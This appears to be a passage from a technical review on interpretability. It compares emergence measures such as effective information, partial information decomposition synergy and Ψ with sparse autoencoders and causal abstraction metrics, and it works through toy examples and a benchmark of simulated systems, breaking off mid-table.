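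The second half of that condition matters for networks because their layers send different inputs to the same output. ReLU maps all negative inputs to zero, and a classifier assigns thousands of different images to one label. Gains can therefore still arise from degeneracy. Suppose that states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, and state 4 leads to itself. These transitions are deterministic, but merging the first three states raises EI from 0.81 bits to 1, as in the sealed chain. Again the gain disappears if the macrostates keep the weights 3/4 and 1/4. One of Jansma and Hoel's example systems is also fully deterministic but degenerate, and it has an emergent hierarchy. In CP terms, no macroscale can gain more over a deterministic micro level than the micro level's degeneracy.

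If an EI search on one layer of a network can group the layer's inputs and outputs separately, the highest EI it can reach is the logarithm of the number of distinct outputs. It reaches this maximum by merging two inputs whenever the layer maps them to exactly the same output. The result is a valid abstraction, but any function has one like it, including a layer with random weights. It restates what the layer computes and doesn't show which distinctions among the outputs the rest of the network uses, or how to express them in terms of a few features.

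To get more interesting results from EI, a researcher has to reintroduce uncertainty. They can round activations into a few bins, so that states in the same bin can lead to different successors, or study a few neurons while the rest vary. Studies that measure EI while small networks train face the same choices. Language models also add uncertainty when they generate text, because they usually pick the next token at random from the predicted distribution. In the first two cases, the uncertainty comes from the researcher's description rather than the network, so an EI gain from merging bins or neurons may reflect how coarsely the researcher chose to measure. Patching experiments don't need this uncertainty, since they can compare two exact runs of the same model.

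## Theory: synergy and sparse features compared

Effective information compares descriptions that merge a system's states to different degrees. Another family of emergence measures merges no states and is based on how information is distributed among the system's parts. Under these measures, a property of the whole is emergent if the parts together predict something that no part predicts alone, which is called synergy. Whether the measures favour the same features as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) depends on what counts as a part. If the parts are neurons, a feature that several neurons represent jointly seems to fit the definition, and calculations partly support the match. If the parts are the SAE's own latents, the same feature can lose all of its synergy.

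### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition (PID) splits the information that several sources carry about a target. Two sources, *X₁* and *X₂*, can carry information about a target *Y* in four ways. Some of it may be redundant, so that either source alone supplies it. Each source may also have unique information that the other lacks. Synergistic information is available only from both together. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, give the example of a pair of eyes. Someone who closes one eye still sees colour, so that information is redundant, but the perception of depth that comes from comparing the two views is synergistic. In symbols,

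$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_1+\mathrm{Un}_2+\mathrm{Syn}$$

$$I(X_1;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_1,\qquad I(X_2;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_2$$

The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual informations, which a researcher can estimate from data. That leaves three equations for four unknowns, so PID needs one more rule. A common choice is minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets redundancy equal to the information in the weaker source:

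$$\mathrm{Red}=\min\{I(X_1;Y),\,I(X_2;Y)\}$$

Under the MMI rule, the weaker source never has unique information, and synergy is the information it adds once the stronger source is known. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, showed that three earlier definitions of PID all reduce to MMI when the variables are Gaussian and the target is a single variable. In other settings the definitions can disagree, so a result found with one may not repeat with another.

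The standard example of pure synergy is XOR (exclusive or). If *Y* is 1 when two fair coins land differently and 0 when they land the same, neither coin alone gives any information about *Y*, but both together determine it. Redundancy and unique information are therefore 0, and synergy is 1 bit. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses XOR to hide a message. One source holds a message bit XORed with a random bit, and the other holds the random bit. Each source looks random on its own, but combining them recovers the message.

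PID has a single target, but a network or a brain has many parts in its future as well as in its present. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) introduced integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which splits the information in both the present and the future. For two parts, four kinds of information now and four kinds later make 16 terms. For example, Un¹→Un² is information that moves from the first part to the second, and Syn→Syn is information that exists only in the combination of the parts at both times. Again there are only 15 equations for 16 unknowns, so the researcher has to choose a rule for redundancy that covers both the present and the future.

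Three small systems show how ΦID gives more detail than an older measure. Each has two parts that start as random bits. In the first system, one part copies the other. In the second, one part becomes the XOR of the two bits, and the other part is random. In the third, both parts become random, except that their XOR stays the same. The older measure subtracts what each part predicts about its own future from what the whole predicts, and gives 1 bit for all three. ΦID classifies the first as transfer between parts, the second as synergy that ends up in one part (which the theory calls downward causation), and the third as synergy that persists as synergy (causal decoupling). The copying system has no synergy, and it loosely resembles how the name mover heads in GPT-2 small copy "Mary".

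### Three tests of emergence

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, built a theory of emergence on PID, four years before the work on closure. They start from a macrovariable *V* that someone can compute from the system's current state *X*, possibly with some noise. Since *V* comes from the parts, all the parts together already know everything that *V* does. *V* can still predict something about the future that no single part can predict, and that is what they call causal emergence. In its simplest version, the definition is

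$$\mathrm{Un}(V_t;X_{t'}\mid X_t)>0$$

where *t′* is a later time and the comparison is with each part separately. A stricter version compares *V* with groups of up to *k* parts. An SAE latent is a function of the activations, so it qualifies as a *V* without any adjustment. The difficulty is that the test needs the joint statistics of the whole microscopic system, which are very hard to estimate for a layer with hundreds of neurons.

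Another test, for emergence capacity, checks whether the parts have any synergy about their own joint future, without needing a candidate macrovariable. Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has an emergent macrovariable if and only if this synergy is above zero, and that no macrovariable's unique information can exceed it. So if a layer's neurons had no such synergy, no latent in any SAE dictionary for that layer could be emergent. In practice, Riedl and Rosas compute synergy for every pair of parts and take the median, which misses synergy that requires three or more parts. For example, if three neurons jointly encode a parity (whether an even or odd number of them is on), any two of them carry no information about it.

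The practical criterion, Ψ, uses only pairwise mutual informations:

$$\Psi(V)=I(V_t;V_{t'})-\sum_{j}I(X_t^{\,j};V_{t'})$$

This measure takes the information *V* carries about its own future and subtracts the information each part of the system carries about that future. A value below zero is inconclusive, but a value above zero is enough to establish emergence under any definition of PID that meets a few basic conditions, regardless of its redundancy rule.

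Rosas and colleagues tried Ψ on two simulated systems that people often describe as emergent, and on a recording from a monkey's brain. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, they let two moving patterns collide and used the types of pattern on the board as *V*, which gave a Ψ of 0.58. The brain recording came from 64 electrodes on a macaque that was reaching for objects, and *V* was the wrist position that a trained regression model predicted from the electrode signals. Ψ was 1.275 over steps of 8 milliseconds. Predicting wrist position this way is close to what interpretability researchers call probing, in which they train a small model to read some property from a network's activations, and the test would be easy to repeat on a language model. However, a positive result would show only that the property is easier to predict from the probe's output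 than from the separate neurons, not that the network uses the property.

The theory and the tests leave "later" undefined for neural networks. It could mean the next token or the next layer, and the answer may differ between the two.

### Why redundancy can push Ψ below zero

Suppose that ten neurons all hold copies of one bit, which keeps its value over time, and that *V* is that bit. *V* gives 1 bit of information about its own future, and each neuron also gives 1 bit about *V*'s future. The neurons' sum is 10 bits, so Ψ is −9, although the sum counts the same bit ten times. The same thing happened in a simulated flock of ten birds, where *V* was the flock's centre of mass. When the birds had no tendency to avoid one another, they circled a centre that moved slowly and was easy to predict, but each bird predicted it too, and Ψ failed to detect emergence.

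*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding back the information that the sum counted more than once. The first correction adds back the information that all the parts share. In the ten-neuron example, this adds 9 × 1 bit and raises Ψ to 0, the right value for a system with no synergy.

If two more neurons encode another lasting bit in their XOR, and *V* consists of both bits, then Ψ is 2 − 10 = −8, even though there is 1 bit of real synergy. The first correction does nothing, because no information is common to all twelve neurons. Only the third, which reaches groups of ten, recovers the missing bit. Higher corrections need rapidly growing numbers of terms, and they require a choice of redundancy rule, which Ψ itself avoids. For a feature that half of a layer's 768 coordinates share, the full correction would be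 infeasible to compute. Ψ is therefore likely to be strongly negative for any feature that a network stores many times over, whether or not there is also some synergy. Other researchers have used Ψ as a training objective to learn macrovariables in small networks.

### One feature on two neurons

A feature that two neurons represent jointly makes the connection with SAEs concrete. Let *s* be the feature, a Gaussian variable with variance 1, and let *z* be another feature with the same distribution, independent of *s*. The two neurons mix them:

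$$n_1=s+z+\varepsilon_1,\qquad n_2=s-z+\varepsilon_2$$

The noise terms ε are independent and have variance 0.01. Each neuron's variance is 2.01, and *s* accounts for a share of 1/2.01 of it. Barrett's formulas for Gaussian variables then give

$$I(s;n_1)=I(s;n_2)=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-1/2.01}\approx 0.50$$

$$I(s;n_1,n_2)=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-2/2.01}\approx 3.83$$

Each neuron alone carries little information about *s*, because its activation mixes *s* with *z*. Together they reveal *s*, because adding their activations cancels *z*. Under MMI, the redundancy is 0.50 bits, neither neuron has unique information, and the synergy is 3.83 − 0.50 = 3.33 bits.

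One can take the neurons' sum, *n₁ + n₂*, and difference, *n₁ − n₂*, as the parts instead of the neurons themselves. This doesn't change the network, and the sum and difference together contain exactly the same information as the two neurons. The sum is 2*s* plus a little noise, so it carries all 3.83 bits by itself. The difference depends only on *z* and noise.

| Parts | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic | Total |
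|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons *n₁* and *n₂* | 0.50 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.83 |
| Sum and difference | 0 | 3.83 | 0 | 3.83 |

Ψ behaves in the same way. Suppose that *s* keeps its value from one token to the next, that *z* and the noise are new each time, and that *V* is the sum of the two neurons. *V* then carries 3.33 bits of information about its own next value, and each neuron carries 0.49 bits about it. Ψ over the neurons is 2.34 bits, so the feature counts as emergent. If the parts are instead the sum and difference of the neurons, Ψ is 0, because the sum is *V* itself and carries the same information.

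*Greater than the parts*, by Mediano and colleagues, defends this dependence as a feature of the framework, since a theory about wholes and parts should give different answers for different parts. In its XOR example, there is 1 bit of synergy about whether the two coins differ if the parts are the coins themselves, but the same bit is unique information if one of the parts is already "the coins differ".

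The defence is reasonable, but it complicates the comparison with interpretability, where much of the dispute is over which parts to use. An SAE is meant to replace neurons with better parts. If it does this perfectly, each feature sits in one latent, and a feature that was synergistic over neurons becomes unique information over latents. For the same model, a researcher who measures synergy over neurons could therefore conclude that emergence measures and SAEs agree, while one who measures it over latents could conclude that they disagree. *Reconciling emergences* leaves open the closely related question of how mixing sources affects a system's emergence capacity. An electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of several brain sources, much as a polysemantic neuron responds to a mixture of features.

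Synergy over latents could still be useful. If two latents predict the model's output much better together than separately, the dictionary may have split one feature between them, or the model may be combining two features in a later step.

### How much of the synergy is real

The synergy of 3.33 bits depends heavily on the noise variance. With a variance of 1, the synergy falls to 0.50 bits, and with 0.0001 it rises to 6.64 bits. With no noise, the two neurons determine *s* exactly and the synergy is infinite. In a deterministic forward pass, a finite figure therefore depends on the noise or bins that the analyst adds, as it does for effective information.

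The choice of redundancy rule matters less here. The two neurons are uncorrelated, yet MMI assigns them half a bit of redundancy because each carries the same amount of information about *s*. Setting that redundancy to zero would still leave 2.83 bits of synergy, because ordinary information theory fixes the difference between synergy and redundancy.

Barrett raises a more basic doubt, suggesting that for Gaussian variables the reduction in variance may be a better measure than mutual information, although it is not symmetric. The variance of *s* is 1 when neither neuron is known, about 0.50 when one is known, and about 0.005 when both are known. The pair removes exactly the sum of what each neuron removes separately, so the net synergy in variance is zero. Synergy appears when the reduction is measured in bits, because the logarithm gives the last half of the variance much more weight than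 the first. Someone who reads features from activations with linear probes and scores them by variance explained would find that each neuron accounts for about half of the variance.

The zero for the sum and difference also depends on the target being *s* alone. The emergence capacity test uses the joint future of both parts as its target, and MMI can then give positive synergy for unrelated parts. For example, if two unrelated bits each keep their value, each predicts 1 bit of the joint future and the pair predicts 2. MMI counts the smaller individual amount, 1 bit, as redundant, which leaves 1 bit of synergy even though neither bit helps to predict the other. Two separate latents, each tracking its own feature from token to token, would therefore look synergistic. Barrett's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes a single target variable. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that MMI can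 find redundancy between uncorrelated sources, and recommend first testing any software on four simple systems with known answers, one of which distinguishes MMI from a rival rule. The ranking behind the synergistic core also uses MMI, so it would benefit from the same check.

### Superposition and sparsity

The two-neuron example is simpler than superposition as *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) defined it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that neurons can also become polysemantic merely because the features sit at an angle to them. This is what happens in the example, which has two features in two neurons, along two directions at right angles. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) requires superposition to have overlapping directions that a single decoder can still read back.

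The example is also a poor test of an SAE. Because *s* and *z* are Gaussian with equal variance, the two neurons' activations have the same distribution in every direction, so training an SAE on them would not favor the direction of *s*. The synergy calculation identified that direction only because *s* was its chosen target. SAEs depend on features that are off most of the time, so in a fairer version *s* and *z* switch on and off independently, with strength 1 when on and no noise.

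| How often each feature is on | Information about *s* in both neurons (bits) | Synergy over the neurons (bits) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 input in 10 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 17% |
| 1 input in 100 | 0.081 | 0.0015 | 2% |

As the features become rarer, the synergy almost disappears. When *z* is off, both neurons encode *s*, so either one is enough to recover it. The sparsity that allows an SAE to separate the features therefore also makes the neurons' information about them redundant.

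True superposition behaves similarly. In the earlier arrangement, three features share two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart and the first feature along the first neuron's axis. Each feature is on in one input out of ten. The two neurons together carry 0.46 bits about each feature. None of this is synergistic for the first feature, because the first neuron carries it all. For each of the other two, 0.07 bits are synergistic. With one latent per feature and the cut-off at zero, each latent tracks its own feature except when all three are on at once, and the other latents add less than 0.001 bits about that feature. Superposition over neurons can thus produce synergy, but the amount is modest and depends on the features' angles to the neuron axes.

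Real layers have far more features than these examples. Even if each feature is rare, many may be active at once, and each neuron's activation is then the sum of many unrelated contributions. This is closer to the Gaussian case, in which a single neuron carries little information about a feature. How synergistic a typical feature is over neurons probably depends more on how many other features are active with it than on how rare it is. But if a feature is spread thinly across hundreds of neurons, a pairwise measure would miss most of the synergy, because any two neurons together would still carry very little information about the feature.

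### Readable features that score low, unreadable variables that score high

The easiest features to interpret are those that a single neuron represents cleanly. *Reconciling emergences* proves that a macrovariable that is a function of one part never passes its test for emergence, so these features can't count as emergent. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, so the test might exclude few of these features in practice. If the parts are SAE latents instead of neurons, though, the test would exclude every feature that the SAE captures in one latent.

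Features that a model stores redundantly would also score low. If the output of each name mover head in GPT-2 small reveals the name "Mary", the sources of a macrovariable for the answer are mostly redundant, and Ψ would tend to be negative. Riedl and Rosas associate redundancy with robustness and synergy with fragility, because a synergistic code fails if one of its parts does. The small effect of ablating the name movers fits this association. However, a PID computed on normal runs would miss the most important redundancy in the circuit, the backup heads that replace the ablated name movers, because those heads carry little information before the ablation.

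Parities have the opposite problem. The first example of emergence in *Reconciling emergences* is a set of random bits whose parity tends to persist from one step to the next, although no smaller group of the bits predicts anything. In a layer of neurons, the equivalent would be "an even number of these forty neurons are on". This property is well defined, but knowing it would not help a researcher understand what the model represents.

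An SAE would also have trouble expressing parity. A latent is a weighted sum with a cut-off, so no single latent can compute even the XOR of two neurons, which is on when exactly one of them is on. Two latents can do it, one for "the first is on and the second is off" and one for the reverse. Each is easy to describe, and the XOR is on when either latent is on. For the parity of ten neurons, the same approach needs 512 latents, one for each pattern with an odd number of neurons on.

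Parities can turn up even in simple computations. Riedl and Rosas work through an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both of its random inputs are 1. Its output carries 0.81 bits. They measure synergy as the most someone can reveal about the output without revealing anything about either input alone, which is 0.31 bits here (MMI would give 0.50). Revealing whether the inputs differ, which is a parity, achieves this maximum. An interpretability researcher would describe the same gate as checking that two conditions hold, without mentioning the parity.

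These examples don't mean that synergistic variables are usually meaningless. Synergy is always measured relative to a target, and if the target is the model's next token, most parities of its neurons should predict nothing and score zero. Parities that matter to a task, such as the parity of a string of bits that a network has to check, have a readable meaning. The risk of picking out meaningless variables is greater for the emergence capacity test because its target is the system's own future state. Any combination that persists therefore raises the score, even if it never affects the output.

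Synergy can also single out components that don't represent the feature. Suppose *n₁* is still *s* + *z* but the other neuron holds only *z*, with the same noise as before. That neuron carries no information about *s*, but it allows the rest of the network to subtract *z* from *n₁*, and the synergy is about 2.34 bits. Barrett's explanation of such cases is that the extra source accounts for why the other has taken its value. Patching would also flag the neuron as mattering for *s* if later layers do the subtraction, while an SAE would correctly label it as representing *z*.

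### Riedl and Rosas on emergence and causal abstraction

In their October 2026 paper, Riedl and Rosas propose calling an AI system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They apply this requirement to attention heads, groups of AI agents and people working with AI. They contrast it with the "emergent abilities" reported when scores jump as models get larger, which can be an effect of how the score is calculated. The requirement makes claims of emergence falsifiable, since someone can measure synergy and find none. However, synergy depends on how the system is divided into parts, so a claim that a feature like *s* is emergent would have to state whether the parts are neurons or latents.

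Riedl and Rosas respond to the objection that simpler measures such as mutual information would do by saying that they don't want to replace these measures, only to clarify what each one mixes together. Another possible objection is that O-information, a single number for the balance between synergy and redundancy, would work just as well and is easier to compute. They agree that it is useful, but argue that anyone interpreting it still needs to distinguish synergy from redundancy. They also defend treating transformers, groups of agents and human-AI teams together. They concede that the mechanisms differ and say that experiments must settle whether the shared framework is more than an analogy.

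The remaining objection is that other frameworks, including causal abstraction, already deal with interactions among many parts. Riedl and Rosas reply that causal abstraction identifies macroscopic variables but does not classify the type of information they carry about a target. PID does, so the two are complementary.

This holds in the two-neuron example, with a qualification. Causal abstraction would accept *s* as a high-level variable whether a researcher describes the layer by its neurons or by their sum and difference, as in the rotated network that Geiger and colleagues analysed, because intervening on *s* has the same effects. But the PID label changes from synergistic to unique. The label therefore describes how the variable relates to a chosen set of parts, and is not evidence that the variable is the right one. It would be natural to find the variables by intervention first, then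 use PID to describe how the neurons or heads store them. Starting from PID is harder to justify, because a high score over neurons could belong to a feature, a parity or a neuron that only helps with subtraction.

The same qualification applies to an entry in their summary of PID's principles, where they write that synergistic information can't be traced to particular locations and that modular interpretability fails on it. This is true by definition when the locations are neurons. But the change of coordinates that removed the synergy of *s* also gave *s* a definite location, which is what SAEs try to do. The entry would be right about any synergistic variable for which an SAE could not do this.

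Riedl and Rosas also suggest a way to connect the two approaches on real models. They cite research on belief tracking that used causal abstraction to find that language models normally represent each character's beliefs separately, and use dedicated integration heads only when a story makes one character's beliefs depend on another's. They describe these heads as synergistic, and predict that prompts requiring such reasoning will raise the synergy of heads in the synergistic core but not of heads outside it. If synergy in the core doesn't rise, they would count the prediction as false. Because this experiment would relate synergy only to a type of prompt, a more direct test of whether the methods agree would be to check if the integration heads identified by causal abstraction are among the most synergistic.

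## Tests on systems whose right high-level description is known

Researchers do not agree on the right high-level description of any large language model, so they need simpler systems to check whether a measure favours the right description. For example, the ideal gas law describes a thin gas, and a logic diagram describes a chip. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than thirty metrics on ten such systems. Only metrics based on causal abstraction reliably separated correct descriptions from faulty ones, but the paper tested no emergence measures. Other researchers have tested emergence measures on systems with a planted macrovariable, meaning one they knew in advance, but these tests are smaller and rarely include a faulty description for contrast.

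### Ten systems and their broken versions

Each system in the benchmark has a low-level simulation, a high-level model and a map that translates values and interventions between the two. Méloux and colleagues wrote the maps by hand, in the constructive form of causal abstraction, in which every high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. They then made broken versions by damaging the simulation, the model or the map.

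| System | Low level | High level | One broken version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | Ideal gas law or Van der Waals equation | Density too high for the law |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Lotka–Volterra equations | Prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast in the equations |
| Heat, one dimension | 1,000 drifting particles | Heat equation | Diffusion set to zero |
| Heat, two dimensions | Vibrating 16 × 16 lattice | Heat equation | Diffusion ten times too strong |
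| Ising model of a magnet | Atoms with spins | Rigid grid of spins | Coupling between spins doubled |
| Tracr transformer | States of a small transformer | Program that ranks three numbers | Ranks reversed |
| Fly gene network | Gene levels in six cells | A signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | Map points to cells that are not neighbours |
| Logic circuit | Single wires | Two-bit adder | OR in place of XOR |
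| Transistor circuit | Voltages | Boolean gates | OR in place of XOR |
| MOS 6502 chip | Transistors or gates | Gates or instruction set | One bit of a register stuck at 0 |

The only neural network in the set comes from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind language models. The program counts, for each number in a list, how many of the others are smaller, so the list 4, 1, 5 gives 1, 0, 2. The algorithm is known because the compiler wrote it into the weights. However, the network was not trained, so it may lack the polysemantic neurons and backup parts found in trained models.

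Méloux and colleagues sort their metrics into four families. Observational metrics compare the outputs of the two levels on ordinary inputs. Functional metrics compare how the outputs respond when the inputs change. Information-theoretic and representational metrics compare what the internal variables encode, for example by training a probe. Causal metrics intervene on both levels and compare the results. Méloux and colleagues rescaled each metric so that 0 means no error and 1 means the maximum, then required a score of at most 0.10 on a valid description and at least 0.15 on an invalid one. They chose these limits after seeing the scores on the same systems, so the limits still need to be tested on new systems.

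### The information bottleneck result

The information bottleneck Lagrangian is a score for a representation *T* of an input *X* that is meant to help predict an output *Y*. It equals *I(X;T)* − β*I(T;Y)*, where β sets the weight of prediction relative to compression, and lower scores are better. A causal version replaces *I(T;Y)* with the drop in uncertainty about *Y* when an experimenter sets *T*. This version is the closest metric in the benchmark to effective information (EI), which also measures a drop in uncertainty after an intervention.

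Both versions gave high errors even to valid descriptions. Méloux and colleagues attribute this to details of the data's distribution that have nothing to do with causal consistency. The rescaling suggests a further reason:

$$\text{score}=\frac{I(X;T)-\beta\,I(T;Y)+\beta\,H(Y)}{H(X)+\beta\,H(Y)}$$

If a system copies one random bit from input to output, and *T* is that bit, the description is perfect. Every quantity in the formula is then 1 bit, so the score is 1/(1 + β). This is 0.5 when β is 1, and it meets the 0.10 limit only when β is at least 9. The causal version gives the same value. A bottleneck score penalises any information that *T* contains about *X*, so it cannot reach zero even for a correct description of a system that uses its input. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against information measures that have no compression penalty, such as EI.

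### The XOR leak

Méloux and colleagues also built six pairs of small systems in which the faulty description looks correct on ordinary inputs. They scored each pair 100 times and used a statistical test to see whether a metric separated the two versions.

In the XOR leak, the description says that an input bit *x* sets a middle bit *m*, which sets the output *y*. The simulation contains two more bits, *a* and *b*, which the description leaves out as irrelevant. In the intact version they are irrelevant, and *y* equals *m*. In the broken version,

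$$y=m\ \text{OR}\ (a\ \text{XOR}\ b)$$

On ordinary inputs, *a* and *b* are both 0, so their XOR is 0, *y* equals *m*, and the outputs agree with the description. Interventions on *x* or *m* don't reveal the fault either, because *y* still equals *m*. But if *x* is 0 and an experimenter changes only *a* to 1, the XOR becomes 1, and *y* becomes 1 where the description predicts 0. Changing both bits to 1 would hide the fault again, so a test has to vary them independently. If it sets *x*, *a* and *b* at random, the output is wrong a quarter of the time.

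The leak resembles the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small, which do little until someone ablates the main name mover heads. A circuit without them would look complete when tested on ordinary sentences.

### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues designed a new metric, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), to catch such faults. With *H* for the high-level model (not entropy), *L* for the simulation and τ for the map, as before, it is

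$$\mathrm{CAE}=\mathbb{E}_{\nu,\mu}\Big[D\big(\mathrm{Solve}(H_{\nu}),\ \tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_{\mu}))\big)\Big]$$

Here ν is an intervention on the high-level model, μ is a matching intervention on the simulation, and *D* is a distance between the two results. The top-down version picks some high-level variables at random, sets each to a value drawn uniformly from its range, and picks a random low-level setting that matches. It then runs both levels and compares the results. The bottom-up version draws the low-level setting first and translates it into a high-level one.

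The test for left-out units treats them all as one dummy variable with no role in the high-level model. In some samples, the procedure overwrites these units with noise, which for bits means new random values. The high-level prediction doesn't change, so any shift in the simulation's output raises the error. This is how CAE detects the XOR leak.

The top-down version uses uniform interventions, as EI does, but measures disagreement rather than information. Because it is an average, it can stay low despite some inconsistency. In the leaky chain from the theory of EI, merging states 1, 2 and 3 gives a macro table with a leaving probability of 0.1, while the true values are 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If half of the interventions are on the merged state and *D* is the difference in probability, the CAE is 0.033, well below the 0.10 limit. Even true values of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 give only 0.083, although an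 EI search would then merge only states 2 and 3. A worst-case version, which some earlier researchers used, would be stricter but harder to estimate from samples.

### How the causal metrics compare

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), developed for neural networks, is an older test of causal abstraction. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the activations for one high-level variable from one run into the other, and makes the same swap in the high-level model. IIA is the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. It checks only the output, so it can miss a wrong intermediate step.

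In the benchmark's example, the simulation computes *m* = 2*x* and then *z* = *m* + 3, while the faulty description has *m* = 3*x* and *z* = (2/3)*m* + 3. Copying *m* from a run with *x* = 2 into a run with *x* = 1 gives *z* = 7 at both levels, because the copied value is 4 in the simulation and 6 in the description. CAE can instead set *m* to 6 at both levels, which gives *z* = 9 in the simulation and *z* = 7 in the description.

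| Case | Fault | Part that changes | IIA detects it | CAE detects it without the left-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounder | An omitted resource alters the prey population | Simulation | No | No |
| XOR leak | Two omitted bits can switch the output on | Simulation | No | No |
| Wrong intermediate | Two errors cancel at the output | Description | No | Yes |
| Spurious mediator | *m* supposedly drives *y*, but only *x* does | Description | Yes | Yes |
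| Unreachable states | A rule is wrong for a value that never occurs naturally | Description | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong direction | *x* supposedly drives *y* directly, but *m* does | Description | No | Yes |

With the left-out test, CAE was the only family of metrics that detected all six. IIA missed the last case, which is puzzling because swapping *m* should change the simulation's output but not the description's prediction. Implementation details may explain the miss.

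On most systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough to detect a wrong description with near certainty. The gas needed more because its simulated pressure is noisy. Rare faults also take more interventions to detect. Méloux and colleagues compiled Tracr networks for lists of 2 to 15 numbers and tested a description that is wrong only when the first number is the smallest. The number of interventions needed for 95% detection rose by about 2.5 for each added list position, regardless of network size. By the same reasoning, if a description of a language model fails on one input in 10,000, it would take about 30,000 interventions to have a 95% chance of detecting a failure.

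CAE can also measure how accurate an approximate description is. For a low-density gas whose pressure is determined by its volume and temperature, CAE was 0.023 for the ideal gas law and 0.014 for the Van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size and attraction of particles. As the density rose, the error of the ideal gas law grew first, and above a density of 0.45 both errors were close to 1.

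The ten systems provide limited evidence for the left-out test because most of them have no left-out units for it to perturb. The gene network has some, and the appendices disagree on whether the logic circuit does. Most of the support therefore comes from the hidden confounder and the XOR leak, which Méloux and colleagues built for the purpose. CAE also only scores a map that someone supplies, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

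### Extending the result to emergence measures

None of the benchmark's metrics, all described in the appendices, is EI, Ψ or a measure of synergy. Méloux and colleagues cite Hoel's and Rosas's work on emergence but don't test the measures from it. The benchmark therefore bears on emergence measures only by analogy.

The result most plausibly extends to measures that use ordinary activity, such as the synergy ranking of attention heads. In the XOR leak, *a* and *b* never vary on ordinary inputs, so they carry no information, and their synergy is zero in both the intact and the broken version. Ψ would miss the leak for the same reason, and more data from ordinary inputs would not help.

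EI is harder to dismiss this way because it uses interventions. In the XOR leak, the EI from *x* to *y* is 1 bit in both versions if *a* and *b* stay at 0. When the experimenter randomises *a* and *b*, EI stays at 1 bit in the intact version but drops to 0.31 bits in the broken one. A synergy measure would also detect the leak, because the randomised pair carries 0.31 bits about *y* and neither bit carries any alone. Emergence measures could therefore detect units that a description leaves out if researchers perturbed those units. But ordinary noise can also lower EI, so a low value would not show that the description is wrong.

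A more basic reason for caution is that emergence measures don't take a high-level model as input. EI takes a simulation and a map, and derives the macro dynamics from them. In four of the six cases, only the high-level description is broken, so EI, Ψ and synergy would give the intact and broken versions identical scores. This would not be a failure, because these measures don't specify a mechanism that could be wrong. Breaking the map would be a fairer test. In the gene network, for example, the information from the signalling cell to cells it doesn't reach should be close to zero.

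The benchmark also defines a correct description as a causally consistent one, which is the property that CAE measures. Emergence measures may measure a different property, such as a gain in reliability, and a benchmark built around that property might rank the metrics differently.

### Searches that recover a planted macrovariable

Zhang and Liu (2022), in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, tested whether an EI-based search finds the right macrovariable from data alone. Their network compresses a system's state into *q* numbers, predicts those numbers one step ahead, and expands the prediction back into a full state. They train it to predict accurately at each value of *q*, then choose the *q* with the largest gain in EI per dimension over the micro level.

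In one test, two sensors recorded the position and velocity of a weight on a spring, with equal and opposite errors. Adding the readings cancelled the errors, much as adding the two neurons cancelled the unwanted feature in the earlier synergy example. The gain peaked at *q* = 2, the true number of variables. The network recovered the position and velocity, while an ordinary network with the same number of parameters failed to recover them.

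The method also recovered Hoel's grouping of the eight-state chain. The third test was a Boolean network of four on-off nodes, in which *A* and *B* each take input from *C* and *D*, and *C* and *D* each take input from *A* and *B*. A node always turns on if both of its inputs are on, and otherwise turns on with probability 0.3. The method sorted the 16 states into the same four groups as Hoel, who counts a pair as on only when both of its nodes are on. This grouping raises EI from 1.15 to 1.55 bits. Counting a pair as on when at least one of its nodes is on lowers EI to 0.04 bits, which illustrates the point in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* that only some coarse-grainings raise EI.

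These successes are weaker evidence for EI than they seem. Zhang and Liu train the compression to predict well and use EI only to select the number of dimensions. In both discrete systems, the merged states also have identical effects, so causal abstraction would accept the same groupings. Neither test includes a case like the leaky chain, where the two criteria disagree. The Boolean network's four groups also appear as clusters of values of a single variable, so a researcher would still have to separate the two pairs before setting one independently of the other.

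*Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) makes EI part of the training objective, subject to a limit on prediction error. It applies the method to simulated flocks, the Game of Life and brain scans. The brain scans have no agreed high-level description, so they cannot show whether the method finds the right one.

### Ψ on flocks and fish

In tests of Ψ, the researcher supplies the macrovariable. The cleanest case is the parity of random bits, which Rosas and colleagues use to illustrate their theory. If the parity persists nine times out of ten and no single bit predicts it, Ψ is 0.53 bits, which is all the information the parity carries about its own future.

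Sas and colleagues calculated Ψ for the centre of mass of ten simulated birds, with 20 runs at each of three settings for how strongly the birds avoid one another. They also applied Ψ to six schools of ten real fish, using another team's public recordings. The table gives Ψ before and after the first correction for redundancy.

| Group | Ψ | Ψ after the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
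| Birds, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
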